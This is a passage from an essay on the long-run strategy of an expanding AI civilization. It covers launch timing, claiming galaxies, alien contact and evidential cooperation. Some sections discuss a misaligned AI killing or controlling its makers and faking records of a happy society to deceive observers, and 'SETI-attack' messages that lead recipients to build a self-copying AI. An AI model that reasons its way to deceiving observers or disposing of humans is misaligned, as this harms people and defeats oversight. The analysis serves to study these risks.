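Even here, speed can make up for a late start. By Sandberg's rule, waiting *d* years to raise your speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂ (as fractions of light speed) gets you to a destination *L* light-years away sooner whenever *L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) is greater than *d*. To get from 70% to 80% of light speed, it is worth waiting up to nine months for a trip to the nearest star and up to about 180 million years for a trip of a billion light-years. A group travelling at 80.1% of light speed would overtake one that left a year earlier at 80% after only 640 light-years.

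Starting with nearby resources can also help. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group sends probes to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of light speed, and they arrive after 240 years. A poorer group can manage only 55% and would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can get there in 214 years. It has to spend at least seven years gathering resources, but more than 40 is too late.

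Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stops improving, and that the group with the most resources would then win. This gives the weaker group a reason to leave early and in secret. Pressure to launch hastily is therefore more likely to come from other people or AIs on Earth than from aliens. An agreement on Earth could remove that pressure if the parties could check that nobody was preparing to cheat.

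### Whether speed favours bad values

Competition might prevent an expanding civilization from choosing how much to prioritize speed. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes colonists who settle around one star, build up their resources and then send "seeds" to others further out. The colonists may start with many different aims, but after many generations, the only ones still near the frontier will be those whose way of life gives the highest sustainable average speed. Hanson expects this selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave unless someone can enforce property rights in places nobody has reached yet.

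In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Most competitors could agree to avoid such waste, since it leaves all of them worse off. Even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would rather make the galaxy into paperclips. Locusts value the burning itself, so nobody can offer them anything better. Carlsmith also suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage because they don't stop to ask whether what they are doing is wrong.

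In the border model, neighbours who travel 1% faster than us would take about 1.5% of the volume we would otherwise have had. If they travelled at light speed and we travelled at 80% of it, they would take 30%. Using more energy also brings diminishing gains. Sending a probe at 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% takes three and a half times as much energy and shortens the journey by less than 1%. Sandberg therefore doubts that expansion has to waste much, since the energy needed for the fastest practical probes is tiny compared with what they can reach.

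These figures hold only if we can keep what we reach first. Sandberg assumes that we can, because a defender could destroy a galaxy's resources rather than surrender them. Carlsmith is less sure, and one commenter on his talk puts the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%. The same commenter estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the value of the future, which is far more than any plausible delay would lose.

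Within a single civilization, the danger that selection will change its values depends on how it travels. Colonists who moved ten light-years at a time would need 10,000 generations to cross the Milky Way, which gives selection plenty of time to act. Direct launches involve only two or three generations. A probe that stops every billion light-years to regain speed makes about a dozen stops before it reaches the limit of its range. An AI that wants its distant copies to keep its values should therefore prefer long direct flights and check that each copy's goals match the original's.

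Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". If no one can enforce an agreement across intergalactic distances, that era ends soon after the first launches. Rules for the frontier would have to be ready before then, and spending a few centuries preparing them seems better than launching early.

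Selection also operates between civilizations. Those that spread quickly and last a long time will hold most of the inhabited universe, unless slower ones are far more numerous. Any neighbours we meet are therefore likely to be fast, even if the average civilization never leaves home. But they don't have to consume everything they reach. A civilization that hopes to keep spreading after it meets others may do better by sharing space than by fighting over it, and stripping every star it reaches would show others that it was dangerous. The most aggressive civilizations also may not last. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that such societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could settle much of the galaxy.

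Someone at the talk asked Carlsmith whether a civilization that restrained competition at home would lose to alien locusts. He accepted that it would lose or get caught in wasteful arms races if it met any, but he guesses that life is too rare for us to meet them. If he is right, strict limits on what our descendants may become would put them at little competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage could be larger in regions that other civilizations can also reach, though an AI can forbid its probes to value consumption for its own sake without slowing them down.

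### The case for staying at home

Some writers think that an advanced civilization shouldn't expand at all. In an article for Nautilus, Torres argues that colonizing space could make humanity's annihilation more likely, even if there are no aliens. Scattered populations would evolve in different directions, with no authority able to keep the peace between them. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed", though it agrees that the risk of suffering on a vast scale deserves attention.

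A more troubling version of the argument involves vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at light speed and destroy everything it reached. If an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay, and each settled star system had a one in a million chance of doing so, then at least one of a billion independent systems would almost certainly trigger it.

How much weight this deserves depends on who else exists. If the space we could reach is otherwise empty, staying at home would prevent those billion gambles. If other civilizations can reach it too, they would take similar gambles whatever we did, so our restraint would protect much less. The calculation also assumes that each system decides for itself. If all the systems followed the same well-tested rules against dangerous experiments, the total risk could be far lower.

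In a self-published paper, *Against Grabby Expansion*, Sebastian (2026) rejects the idea that intelligence tends to expand. He thinks people who predict expansion are projecting modern industrial economics onto aliens, and that expanding lineages exhaust themselves because the burden of expansion grows faster than their reach. In his simulation, populations that keep themselves in balance last 4.5 times as long as expanding ones. But he built that growing burden into the simulation, and acknowledges that the result isn't independent evidence for it.

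The resource demands are also hard to reconcile with a launch that takes six hours of sunlight and no extra energy for distant targets. Coordinating widely separated settlements would certainly take a lot of resources, but a civilization could expand without trying to coordinate them.

Sebastian's proposal to design AIs that maintain themselves and have no drive to grow doesn't depend on his theory about aliens. It could suit a designer who isn't sure of an AI's goals. As with Riché's removable aversion to colonizing space, people could reconsider later. Waiting a million years to expand would lose only about a tenth of one percent, even with neighbours a billion light-years away.

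### Claiming space first and deciding later

One compromise is for an AI to launch probes early and expand as fast as it can, but leave important decisions open, such as what to use the galaxies for. The probes would secure each galaxy, use only the resources they needed, and wait for instructions.

Makers can launch probes before deciding what instructions to give them, because a message at light speed overtakes a slower probe. Probes that go more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe can't report back, but instructions only have to travel one way. Ignoring the expansion of space, a message sent up to *x*(1/*v* − 1) years after the launch reaches a galaxy *x* light-years away before the probe does, where *v* is the probe's speed as a fraction of light speed. Faster probes therefore leave less time to decide. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, the makers have 250 million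 years if the probe travels at 80% of light speed and about 10 million if it travels at 99%.

Waiting also wouldn't necessarily waste much, since computing should become more efficient as the universe cools. Sandberg notes that using resources too early could reduce what they might eventually achieve by a factor of 10^30. If that is roughly right, probes that held a galaxy and did little else for a very long time would give up almost nothing, as long as they could stop its stars from burning through their fuel.

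The weak point is that a probe has to recognise a genuine message after hundreds of millions of years and accept a change of plan, while rejecting forgeries. Anyone who controlled the transmitter, including someone who had seized power on Earth long after the launch, could redirect the probes in every galaxy at once. Making the probes harder to redirect would protect against this, but would also make honest mistakes harder to correct.

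Suppose there is a 1% chance that the probes don't accept the final decision, and that this would lose half the value of everything they hold. The expected loss is then 0.5%. Waiting at home would take about four million years to lose that much if the borders with other civilizations are a billion light-years away, and about 27 million years if the reachable universe is empty. So if the AI and its makers can answer the main questions within a few million years, they should do so before launching. Launching probes to claim territory first makes sense mainly when a rival from Earth is about to leave, or when nobody expects to answer the remaining questions in that time.

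Claiming space also affects other civilizations. A probe that holds a galaxy others could reach keeps them out, even if its makers haven't yet decided what to do there. The probe might also find a civilization that never expanded, so its makers would need to decide in advance how it should treat one.

Claiming less would reduce these problems. Probes could carry a few fixed rules, such as leaving inhabited planets alone and using no more than a small part of each galaxy, along with permission to hand the rest over to others. But a neighbouring civilization that saw the probes arrive could not easily tell whether they had come to preserve the galaxy or consume it.

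## Preparing for a meeting: conflict, trade, messages and reputation

If other civilizations share the region we can reach, an AI's probes will eventually meet theirs. The first meeting is probably hundreds of millions of years away, but the AI's designers may determine its outcome long before then, because the AI's values, decision theory and commitments could all become permanent. Cook gives this as the main reason the Center on Long-Term Risk's results about distant civilizations matter now.

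### What a fight or a trade does to the stakes

Cook used two deliberately simple models to show how expectations about a meeting can change which universe an AI should plan for. In the conflict model, there is some chance that all the civilizations within reach fight over everything. Each civilization's chance of winning is proportional to the space it holds. The winner gets all the space it would have reached alone, and the others lose everything.

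A fight like this wastes resources, because much of what the losers held is too far away for the winner to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 equal civilizations share a billion galaxies. Each holds 10 million but could have reached 200 million alone. If they fight, each has a 1% chance of ending up with 200 million, so its expected share is 2 million. If a region of the same size contained only four civilizations, too far apart ever to meet, each could reach 200 million.

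| | Expected galaxies for each civilization | Total for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded region, no fight | 10 million | 1,000 million |
| Crowded region, fight | 2 million | 200 million |
| Sparse region | 200 million | 800 million |

A total utilitarian who uses anthropic decision theory compares the totals in the last column. If she thinks the two kinds of region are equally likely, the crowded one counts for slightly more when nobody fights, and the sparse one counts for four times as much when a fight is certain. Once the chance of a fight in the crowded region passes 25%, the sparse region counts for more, and she should make most of her decisions as though nobody else will turn up.

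She still has a reason to prevent wars. She can use the model to weigh choices whose value depends on how much space she ends up with, such as how carefully to use it. But reducing the chance of a fight helps only in the crowded region, where lowering it by ten percentage points saves an expected 80 million galaxies.

Since each civilization expects only 2 million galaxies from fighting, it should prefer any settlement that leaves it with more. The difficulty is trusting the others to keep to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may be better at this than people are. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trust. If any of these methods works between civilizations that have just met, a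 settlement becomes more likely, and the total utilitarian goes back to planning for a universe that contains other civilizations.

The trade model concerns average utilitarians, who on the earlier figures should give company a weight of only about 11%. Trade raises that weight by letting a civilization influence others' resources as well as its own. Suppose a civilization can either produce one unit of welfare itself or spend the same resources on a trade that produces *x* units elsewhere. It should trade whenever *x* is more than 1.

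In Cook's model, the share of possible trades that return more than *x* is e^(−*kx*), so a smaller *k* means better trades. When *k* is 1, 37% of trades are worthwhile and 14% return at least double. When *k* is 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%. If each unit of a civilization's resources could be used in one such trade, drawn at random, they would go 1.37 times as far when *k* is 1 and about ten times as far when *k* is 0.1. Scaling up the 11% accordingly gives company a weight of about 14% when *k* is 1 and 55% when *k* is 0.1.

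So an average utilitarian needs to expect very good trades before a universe with other civilizations becomes the main case to plan for. Such trades are conceivable. Shipping goods between galaxies would rarely be worthwhile, but two civilizations could exchange promises about how each will use its own space. For example, a civilization that mainly wanted knowledge might agree to avoid computations that involve suffering, since it would give up little by doing so. But Cook assumes that the other side's gains don't change how many individuals exist or how well off they are, which is convenient for an average utilitarian and may not be true.

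### The danger of listening

Signals travel faster than ships, so first contact would probably be a message. A civilization that expands at 80% of light speed has filled only about half the volume its signals have reached. Young civilizations in the other half could be listening, and the expanding civilization might want to take them over before its ships arrive.

In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Turchin describes a "SETI-attack", named after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In such an attack, a civilization broadcasts a description of an AI that aims to copy itself, and the recipients build the AI. Broadcasting uses few resources compared with the galaxies at stake, so even a small chance of success could make it worthwhile.

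The sender of a message could get a program run without having seen our computers or breaking into one. It could explain how to build a machine to run the program and promise that the result will cure every disease, and some people would want to try. If astronomers had received such a message in the 1930s, they would have had decades to study it before anyone owned a computer, but today the message would probably be online within days.

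A better reply is that senders close enough to reach us should be easy to see. A civilization with the energy of a galaxy could make a beacon that nobody could miss, and we have found none. The sender might be aiming at listeners with a certain level of technology, but that is an extra assumption made to fit the silence. Fast ships would also leave few places where a message could arrive first. If ships travel at 99% of light speed, they have yet to reach only 3% of the volume that signals have reached.

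The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes an estimate of 0.1–0.2% for the chance that listening for alien signals causes human extinction within 1,000 years, which its author calls "non-robust". The estimate combines a 99% chance that at least one of the counterarguments succeeds with a 10–20% chance of extinction if none does. In Cook's model, light from a new expanding civilization is very unlikely to reach us in that time, so most of the danger would come from civilizations whose signals are already here but which we have overlooked.

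Computer security specialist Bruce Schneier was not very worried either. In *Malware from Space* (2018), he quotes a paper's claim that nobody can decontaminate a complex message "with certainty", and comments that our own malicious AIs are the more likely threat. He seems right about the size of the risk, but the point about decontamination still matters for anyone who receives a message.

### Hiding, or looking for friends

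Sending messages could be dangerous in a different way. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the *dark forest* hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. Its premises are that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, especially across such distances, and that a weak civilization may suddenly become strong through a burst of technological progress. Each civilization therefore has a reason to hide, and to destroy any other it finds before the other becomes a threat.

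Naudé illustrates this with a game. If Earth broadcasts, a hidden neighbour can reply, stay silent or strike. A reply or silence is worth nothing to either side. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the neighbour by removing a possible enemy. The neighbour therefore strikes, so Earth does best to keep quiet.

The conclusion depends largely on these payoffs, which give friendly contact no value and a strike no downside, although Naudé acknowledges that an attack might reveal the attacker's position. Suppose a neighbour has a 1% chance of destroying us if we leave it alone, but attacking it gives a third civilization a 2% chance of finding and destroying us. If we care only about survival, we should leave the neighbour alone. Naudé also warns that the hypothesis may project human habits onto minds with a different history, and that advanced AIs might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other.

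Some ways of living would make a civilization more vulnerable. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) consider travellers who move so close to light speed that 10,000 years pass outside for each year on board. Reiss and Feng think these travellers would have a strong motive to hide, because their ships would be easy to destroy and a dangerous rival could appear in what felt to them like a short time.

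Others could detect an expanding AI by its waste heat. To stay hidden, it would have to give up nearly all of its 20 billion galaxies, unless it could expand without visible changes, like Vinding's quiet civilizations. It would lose almost nothing by comparison if it didn't broadcast, so the dark forest is a much better argument for radio silence than for staying at home.

Naudé also concludes that we should speed up AI development to defend ourselves. The timescales make this a bad tradeoff. Naudé cites an estimate of about 500 million years until we meet an expanding civilization, and spending an extra century on making AI safe would take one five-millionth of that time.

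In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Borisenko (November 2026) argues that we should look specifically for friendly civilizations. Those that cooperate can defend each other against an aggressor, so they should outlast hostile ones and become the majority. This is a real problem for the dark forest, because collective defence makes it more likely that somebody will punish a first strike.

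Borisenko then reasons that cooperative civilizations would settle new planets to keep their neighbours within easy communication range. Over a billion years they would spread through the galaxy, leaving some planets free. At least one civilization would almost certainly be within 100 light-years of us, and it might signal to us by laser for a day at a time, perhaps once a decade. Borisenko calculates that a telescope only 24 centimetres across could detect such a beacon from 50 light-years away, if it observed at the right wavelength for 20 hours.

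The near certainty depends on many assumptions about what aliens want and when they would stop settling. It also assumes that life and intelligence arise often enough to start the process. Borisenko accepts that even 1,000 years of failed searches wouldn't completely rule out such civilizations, so we would learn little from silence. Still, searching takes few resources and reveals nothing about us. A successful search would raise a harder problem, because a hostile sender would have every reason to use the same friendly beacon.

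### What an AI should do with a signal

Astronomers have a protocol for a confirmed detection. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) asks discoverers to check the signal with several facilities and different instruments, to keep tamper-proof records in at least two places, and to send no reply until after international consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies. It doesn't cover messages sent before anyone has detected a signal.

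An AI should do all of this, but it also needs stricter rules, because it could understand a design and start building it before anyone had time to object. It should tell the people responsible for it about the message, study the message on isolated equipment, and treat everything in it as data. It should not run programs, build devices or adopt goals on the sender's advice, even if the argument for doing so is convincing, since a much more capable sender might be able to produce a convincing argument for almost any conclusion.

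The AI loses little by being cautious. If the sender is 100 million light-years away, ships travelling at 80% of light speed will arrive 25 million years after the signal. The possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. If a genuine design would make the future 5% better and a malicious one would destroy it, the AI should be more than 95% sure that the design is genuine before using it.

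A commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us* argues that expert review would be useless, because hardly any message from an advanced sender would be both deadly and easy enough for a human panel to catch. The commenter would rather skip the review and use the technology sooner. But if nobody can tell a safe design from a deadly one, that is a reason to build neither. An exception might be a civilization that already expected to lose control of its own AI, which could reasonably gamble on an alien one.

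The Academy also wants discoverers to publish "any detected information content". That makes sense for a simple greeting, but if a message contains a program or a blueprint, it would be safer to announce the discovery and hold back the content while specialists examine it. Secrecy might give whoever held the only copy a great deal of power. It may also gain only a little time, because anyone else with a suitable telescope might find the same signal. People should use that time to agree on who may do what with the content.

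### Whether a misaligned AI would spare its makers

An AI might also prepare for a meeting by building a good reputation. One hopeful argument is that even an AI with bad goals might let humanity live, because other civilizations could later judge it by how it treated the people who made it.

The argument has four premises. First, the AI can't rule out that it will one day meet other powerful civilizations, or that they will learn about its past. Second, those civilizations will want to know whether they can trust it, and its treatment of weaker beings is evidence. Third, if they decide they can't trust it, it may face war or lose the chance to trade. Fourth, keeping humans alive is a small sacrifice compared with that risk. The conclusion is that the AI should keep us alive, particularly since it could change its mind later but could not bring us back if it had killed us.

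*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces one version of this idea, in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation, to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Turchin argues that the possibility of being observed by an alien AI is enough reason for an AI to spare humanity. He points out that if an AI controlled a galaxy and gave humanity a millionth of its resources, we would have the energy of 100,000 stars.

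The last premise is less secure than it looks. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but Yudkowsky stresses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a sacrifice being small isn't a reason to make it. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and a person with that fortune doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

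Sunlight may not be the AI's largest loss from sparing humans either. If there is a one in a million chance that surviving humans build a rival AI that takes half of everything, the expected loss is about 1,000 times as large as the loss of sunlight. Turchin replies that an AI could prevent this without killing anyone. That is probably true, but the AI would have to keep people under close control.

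How much this argument affects an AI also depends on its decision theory. An AI that follows causal decision theory cares only about observers who might find out what it did and respond. If it becomes confident that nobody else will come within its reach, the argument gives it no reason to spare us. Even if it expects a meeting, it might spare us only until the meeting is over.

For an evidential reasoner, the argument can favor either sparing humans or killing them. Sparing them might be good news, because AIs that show restraint might tend to get along with others. But killing them might be better news if ruthless AIs tend to survive. The AI has never observed another civilization, so it has little basis for deciding which is true.

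The argument is strongest for an updateless reasoner, which chooses a policy that other AIs reasoning in the same way will also follow. Any of them could be the weaker side at a meeting, so all of them might gain from a policy of sparing the weak. But that policy could protect weaker AIs and not the people who built them, because humans have little to bargain with. If we can't tell whether an AI will spare us before we build it, its decision to spare us has no influence on whether we build it. Its choice isn't linked to ours in the way the twins' choices are linked to each other.

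Alien AIs that care about their own makers are plausible, given the earlier guess that two thirds of technological species keep control of their AIs. They might insist on including us, but only if they also care about the makers of other AIs, and care enough for it to affect how they treat our AIs. Countries sometimes object to how others treat animals, as Australia has over Japanese whaling, but this rarely decides whether they trade.

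### Why the evidence might not persuade anyone

A distant observer would find it hard to check how humans were doing. An AI could force people to look happy, or it could kill them and invent records of a flourishing society. If faking the evidence takes fewer resources than looking after humans, a ruthless AI will fake it. Observers who expect this will ignore the evidence, so no AI will have a reason to provide any.

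Sparing us would take so few resources that it causes a similar problem. If it takes less than a billionth of what an AI has, untrustworthy AIs can do it as easily as trustworthy ones, so it is weak evidence that an AI is trustworthy. Giving humanity a tenth of the AI's galaxies would be much stronger evidence, but the reward would then have to be much larger to justify giving up so much.

If AIs can inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they also have better evidence than the fate of humanity and don't need to infer anything from it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that other AIs needn't expect an AI that robbed humans to rob them too, just as a farmer's neighbours don't expect him to rob them because he takes eggs from his hens.

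Defenders of the argument answer that letting a stranger inspect your mind is dangerous, since it may be more advanced than you and could exploit what it finds. They add that it could show you a false version of its own mind. These are fair reasons to doubt that inspection would be routine at a first meeting. But anyone able to fake a mind could probably fake a history too, so human survival would be persuasive only if observers could check it independently.

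There is also an economic case for restraint that doesn't depend on aliens. Thompson (2025) argues that a greedy AI would stop short of taking everything if it had a lasting interest in what people produced, or if people could flee to a rival AI or withhold future work. All three conditions require humans to produce something the AI wants. That may hold for a while after AI overtakes us, but it is hard to see what we could offer an AI that could fill a galaxy with its own machines.

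Even if the reputational argument succeeds, an AI that keeps humans alive as evidence has no need to give them freedom, comfort or a say in anything. For someone mainly concerned about suffering, a very long future like that could be worse than extinction.

It would also leave almost everything beyond Earth to the AI's bad goals. The argument also wouldn't protect us from an AI that killed people before it could plan for meetings hundreds of millions of years away. Designers should therefore give the argument no weight when deciding whether an AI is safe to build.

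The same reasoning is more useful for an AI that already has good goals. It would want to treat humans well anyway, and a history of doing so might help it reach settlements with its neighbours. It could keep detailed, tamper-resistant records from the start and let any visitors talk to people freely. This would take very few resources, and it would be much harder to arrange convincingly a billion years later.

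## Cooperating with agents that can never be met

If there are many civilizations, most are probably too far away for any signal ever to pass between them and anything from Earth, so an AI can't benefit from building a good reputation with them. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is the proposal that an AI should help some of them anyway, by doing things in its own region that they would value. Agents who think like the AI may be facing the same choice, so its decision to help them is evidence that they are helping it.

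### From a game played by letter to a very large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter sends the same letter to 20 people, who must each choose to cooperate or defect without contacting one another. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, while defecting gives you $5. Whatever the others do, you are $5 better off defecting. Yet each person gets $38 if everybody cooperates and only $5 if everybody defects.

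The letter also says that Hofstadter picked people who think about such puzzles in similar ways. Cooperating is then the better choice for an evidential reasoner if it raises each other participant's probability of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points, because 13% of 19 × $2 is about $5.

Oesterheld argues that we are in a similar position if the universe is large enough, because it would then contain many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. Each could sometimes do a lot for the others' values while giving up little of its own. Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little is left. It could reduce suffering slightly further, which it values at 1, or create a society full of art and science, which other agents would value at 100. Far away, an agent who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of art and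 much misery, which it could easily relieve. If the two think alike, the first agent's decision to create the society is evidence that the second will relieve the misery.

Neither agent will ever see what the other has done, so evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies only to agents that care about what happens in places they can't reach. An agent that only wants to eat ice cream, for example, gains nothing from a distant agent's generosity.

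The agents you help don't have to be the ones who can help you. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, which answers common objections, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) think Alice should help Charlie. If everyone helps the agent whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. By following this rule, Alice gets evidence that Bob follows it too and so helps her.

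### Why an empty sky hardly matters

ECL requires many agents, but they can be anywhere, so our failure to detect other civilizations is almost no evidence against it. In the earlier example with one civilization for every 10^30 stars, we would almost certainly never see another, but a universe of 10^40 stars would contain 10 billion of them.

In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil draw on cosmology and physics to describe three ways the world could be large enough to contain agents we can never meet. Space may be infinite. Our universe may be one of endlessly many bubbles, as the theory of eternal inflation implies. Or, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the universe may keep splitting into branches. The branches most like ours would contain many people who think as we do, but they would mostly share our values too, so we would gain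 less from cooperating with them.

None of this is certain. Nguyen and colleagues cite an analysis that put the probability of space being exactly flat at 98.6% under one set of starting assumptions and 46.2% under another. They also disagree among themselves about whether a finite universe with no other branches or bubbles would be likely to contain enough agents. An AI's confidence in ECL should therefore depend on its beliefs about physics, and could reasonably stay the same even if it searched a billion galaxies and found nobody.

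### How acausal trade differs

ECL is easy to confuse with *acausal trade*. In acausal trade, two agents who can't communicate each work out what the other would do, perhaps by simulating the other agent, and keep their side of a bargain only if the other would do the same.

The post *Even if we lose, we win* gives an example. Alice and Bob have $10 each, and a coin toss will give one of them another $10. Both value money logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same to them. Having $10 and facing the toss is then worth as much to each as having $14.14 for certain. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser $5, each is certain to have $15. Once the coin has landed, the winner would rather keep the money. But if Alice and Bob can read each other's source code, the winner can check whether the loser would have paid, and pay only in that case.

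The post applies this to AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity builds an AI with good values and a 90% chance that it builds one that wants only paperclips. Whichever AI gets built could reason about the one that might have existed instead, and give 10% of its resources to human values and 90% to paperclips. The post's author puts the chance that this argument is right at about 50%. The argument requires that the paperclip AI gain less from each extra galaxy than from the one before, and that it agree we had a 10% chance. Looking back, it might decide that our plans never had a realistic chance of working and that it owes us nothing.

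Acausal trade requires a detailed model of a particular partner, while ECL requires only a general reason to think that others will choose as the agent does. More information tends to help a trader, but it can hurt an agent relying on ECL, because once the agent knows what another agent did, its own choice is no longer evidence about the other's.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, thinks that people might be able to take part in ECL but that acausal trade is probably possible only for superhuman AI. He sees no principled line between the two, however. In ECL, you have to consider how a similar agent is reasoning about agents like you to judge what your choice implies about that agent, and acausal trade requires much the same reasoning.

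### A worked example

Suppose *n* other agents share your values and *n* agents share a different set of values. Each agent, including you, has one unit of resources. An agent who defects spends it on its own values, which produces 1 unit of value by those values. An agent who cooperates spends it on the other group's values, which produces *b* units by theirs.

If you cooperate, you should think it more likely that others do too. Let *c_o* be the increase in the chance that each agent with other values cooperates, and *c_s* the increase for each agent who shares your values. Your values then gain *n* × *b* × *c_o* from the other group. They lose the 1 you would have produced yourself, and another *n* × *c_s* because agents who share your values are now more likely to spend their resources on somebody else's. So you should cooperate when

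*n* × *b* × *c_o* > 1 + *n* × *c_s*.

With a million agents in each group and *b* equal to 3, the result depends on the two correlations like this:

| *c_s* | *c_o* | Gain to your values | Loss to your values | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 30,000 | 20,001 | Cooperate |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 15,000 | 20,001 | Defect |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 2,001 | Cooperate |

The correlations in the third row are a tenth as strong as those in the first, but cooperating is still better. When there are many agents, the strength of the correlations hardly matters, and cooperating is better if the ratio *c_o*/*c_s* is greater than about 1/*b*, which is a third in this example.

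The number of agents matters mainly when it is small. With the correlations in the first row, cooperating is worthwhile only if each group has more than 100 agents, because otherwise the unit you give up yourself outweighs everything else. ECL therefore needs a large world.

Nguyen and colleagues use a different model, in which only 10,000 of a million agents share your values. Defecting gives your values $1, and cooperating divides $3 equally among all million agents' values. If your choice has a correlation of 0.002 with those of agents who share your values and 0.001 with those of the rest, defecting is worth about $21 to your values and cooperating about $30. Cooperating again becomes worthwhile when the second correlation is about a third of the first. Agents with other values outnumber those with yours 99 to 1, but each one that cooperates gives your values only 1% of its $3.

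### Whether agents correlate mainly with their own kind

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni raises the main objection to ECL, which is that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the example, if *c_s* is 0.02 and *c_o* is only 0.0005, cooperating gains your values 1,500 and loses them 20,001. Someone who accepted every other step of the argument for ECL should then keep pursuing their own values as before.

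Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) makes a similar case, though he thinks DiGiovanni makes it better. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs, and compatible evidence. People's beliefs depend on their mood and on who tells them something, so even the same person on two different days might reach different conclusions about ECL. The agents most likely to match you on all of this are near-copies of you, who probably want what you want. Some agents with different values may also match you by coincidence, but Buhler doubts you could work out what those values are. If you tried to help them, you would probably give something up and get nothing back.

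One reply is that the reasoning behind ECL is almost the same whatever one values. In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden points out that someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering and someone who mainly wants to create happiness follow the same steps to conclude that they should help each other. Your decision may therefore be similar evidence about what each of them will do. But he also takes the objection seriously, since agents who respond to the argument exactly as you do may tend to share your values. Allowing for his uncertainty, he thinks his decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people with his own.

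That figure supports only limited cooperation. With groups of equal size, a ratio of 10% makes cooperating worthwhile only when *b* is more than 10. An agent should then do others a favour when they gain more than ten times what it gives up, and should expect similar favours in return. If the ratio is 1%, they must gain more than 100 times what it gives up.

Another reply, from Nguyen and colleagues, is that a human charity and a distant superintelligence face the same abstract decision, even though they never choose between the same two actions. Both must decide whether to commit to helping other agents who reason in this way. If they make that decision in similar ways, one's choice can be evidence about the other's, however different their later actions are.

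A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's post objected that making a commitment today doesn't ensure that you will keep it years later, when you face a particular choice and breaking it would be better for your own values. That later choice may be evidence only about agents facing a very similar one, and the more particular the choice is, the fewer such agents there are. The commenter seems right about people, but an AI might be able to rewrite its goals so that it really would keep the commitment, so the appeal to commitment works better for an AI. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects his objection to apply to early AIs and probably to advanced superintelligences, and he wrote in a later comment that it "basically holds up".

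Nobody has found a way to measure *c_o*/*c_s*, and Nguyen and colleagues call its size "highly contested". An AI that took ECL seriously could reasonably look first for favours that help others' values far more than they set back its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding all computations that involve suffering would reduce what the AI achieved by 1%. If agents who care mainly about suffering would value this as much as a 20% increase in what they achieve, and could do the AI's values a favour with the same ratio of benefit to loss, *b* is 20. The favour is then worth doing at Finnveden's ratio of 10%, but not at a ratio of 1%.

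### Agreeing on a compromise without talking

Even agents who all want to cooperate have to decide how much each should give. Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's values produces 1 unit of value for her. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns, so *x* units spent by one person produce √(2*x*) units of value for him. If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16.

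If they each spend 2 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. Both do better because Bob's last few units achieve little for his own values and more for Alice's. But many other divisions would also leave both of them better off:

| Spent on Bob's values by each person | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing by Alice, all 5 by Bob (no cooperation) | 10 | 3.16 |
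| 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.84 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |

Alice wants each of them to spend close to 1.25 units on Bob's values, and Bob wants close to 2.5. Agents in different universes can't negotiate, so they have to arrive at the same answer separately.

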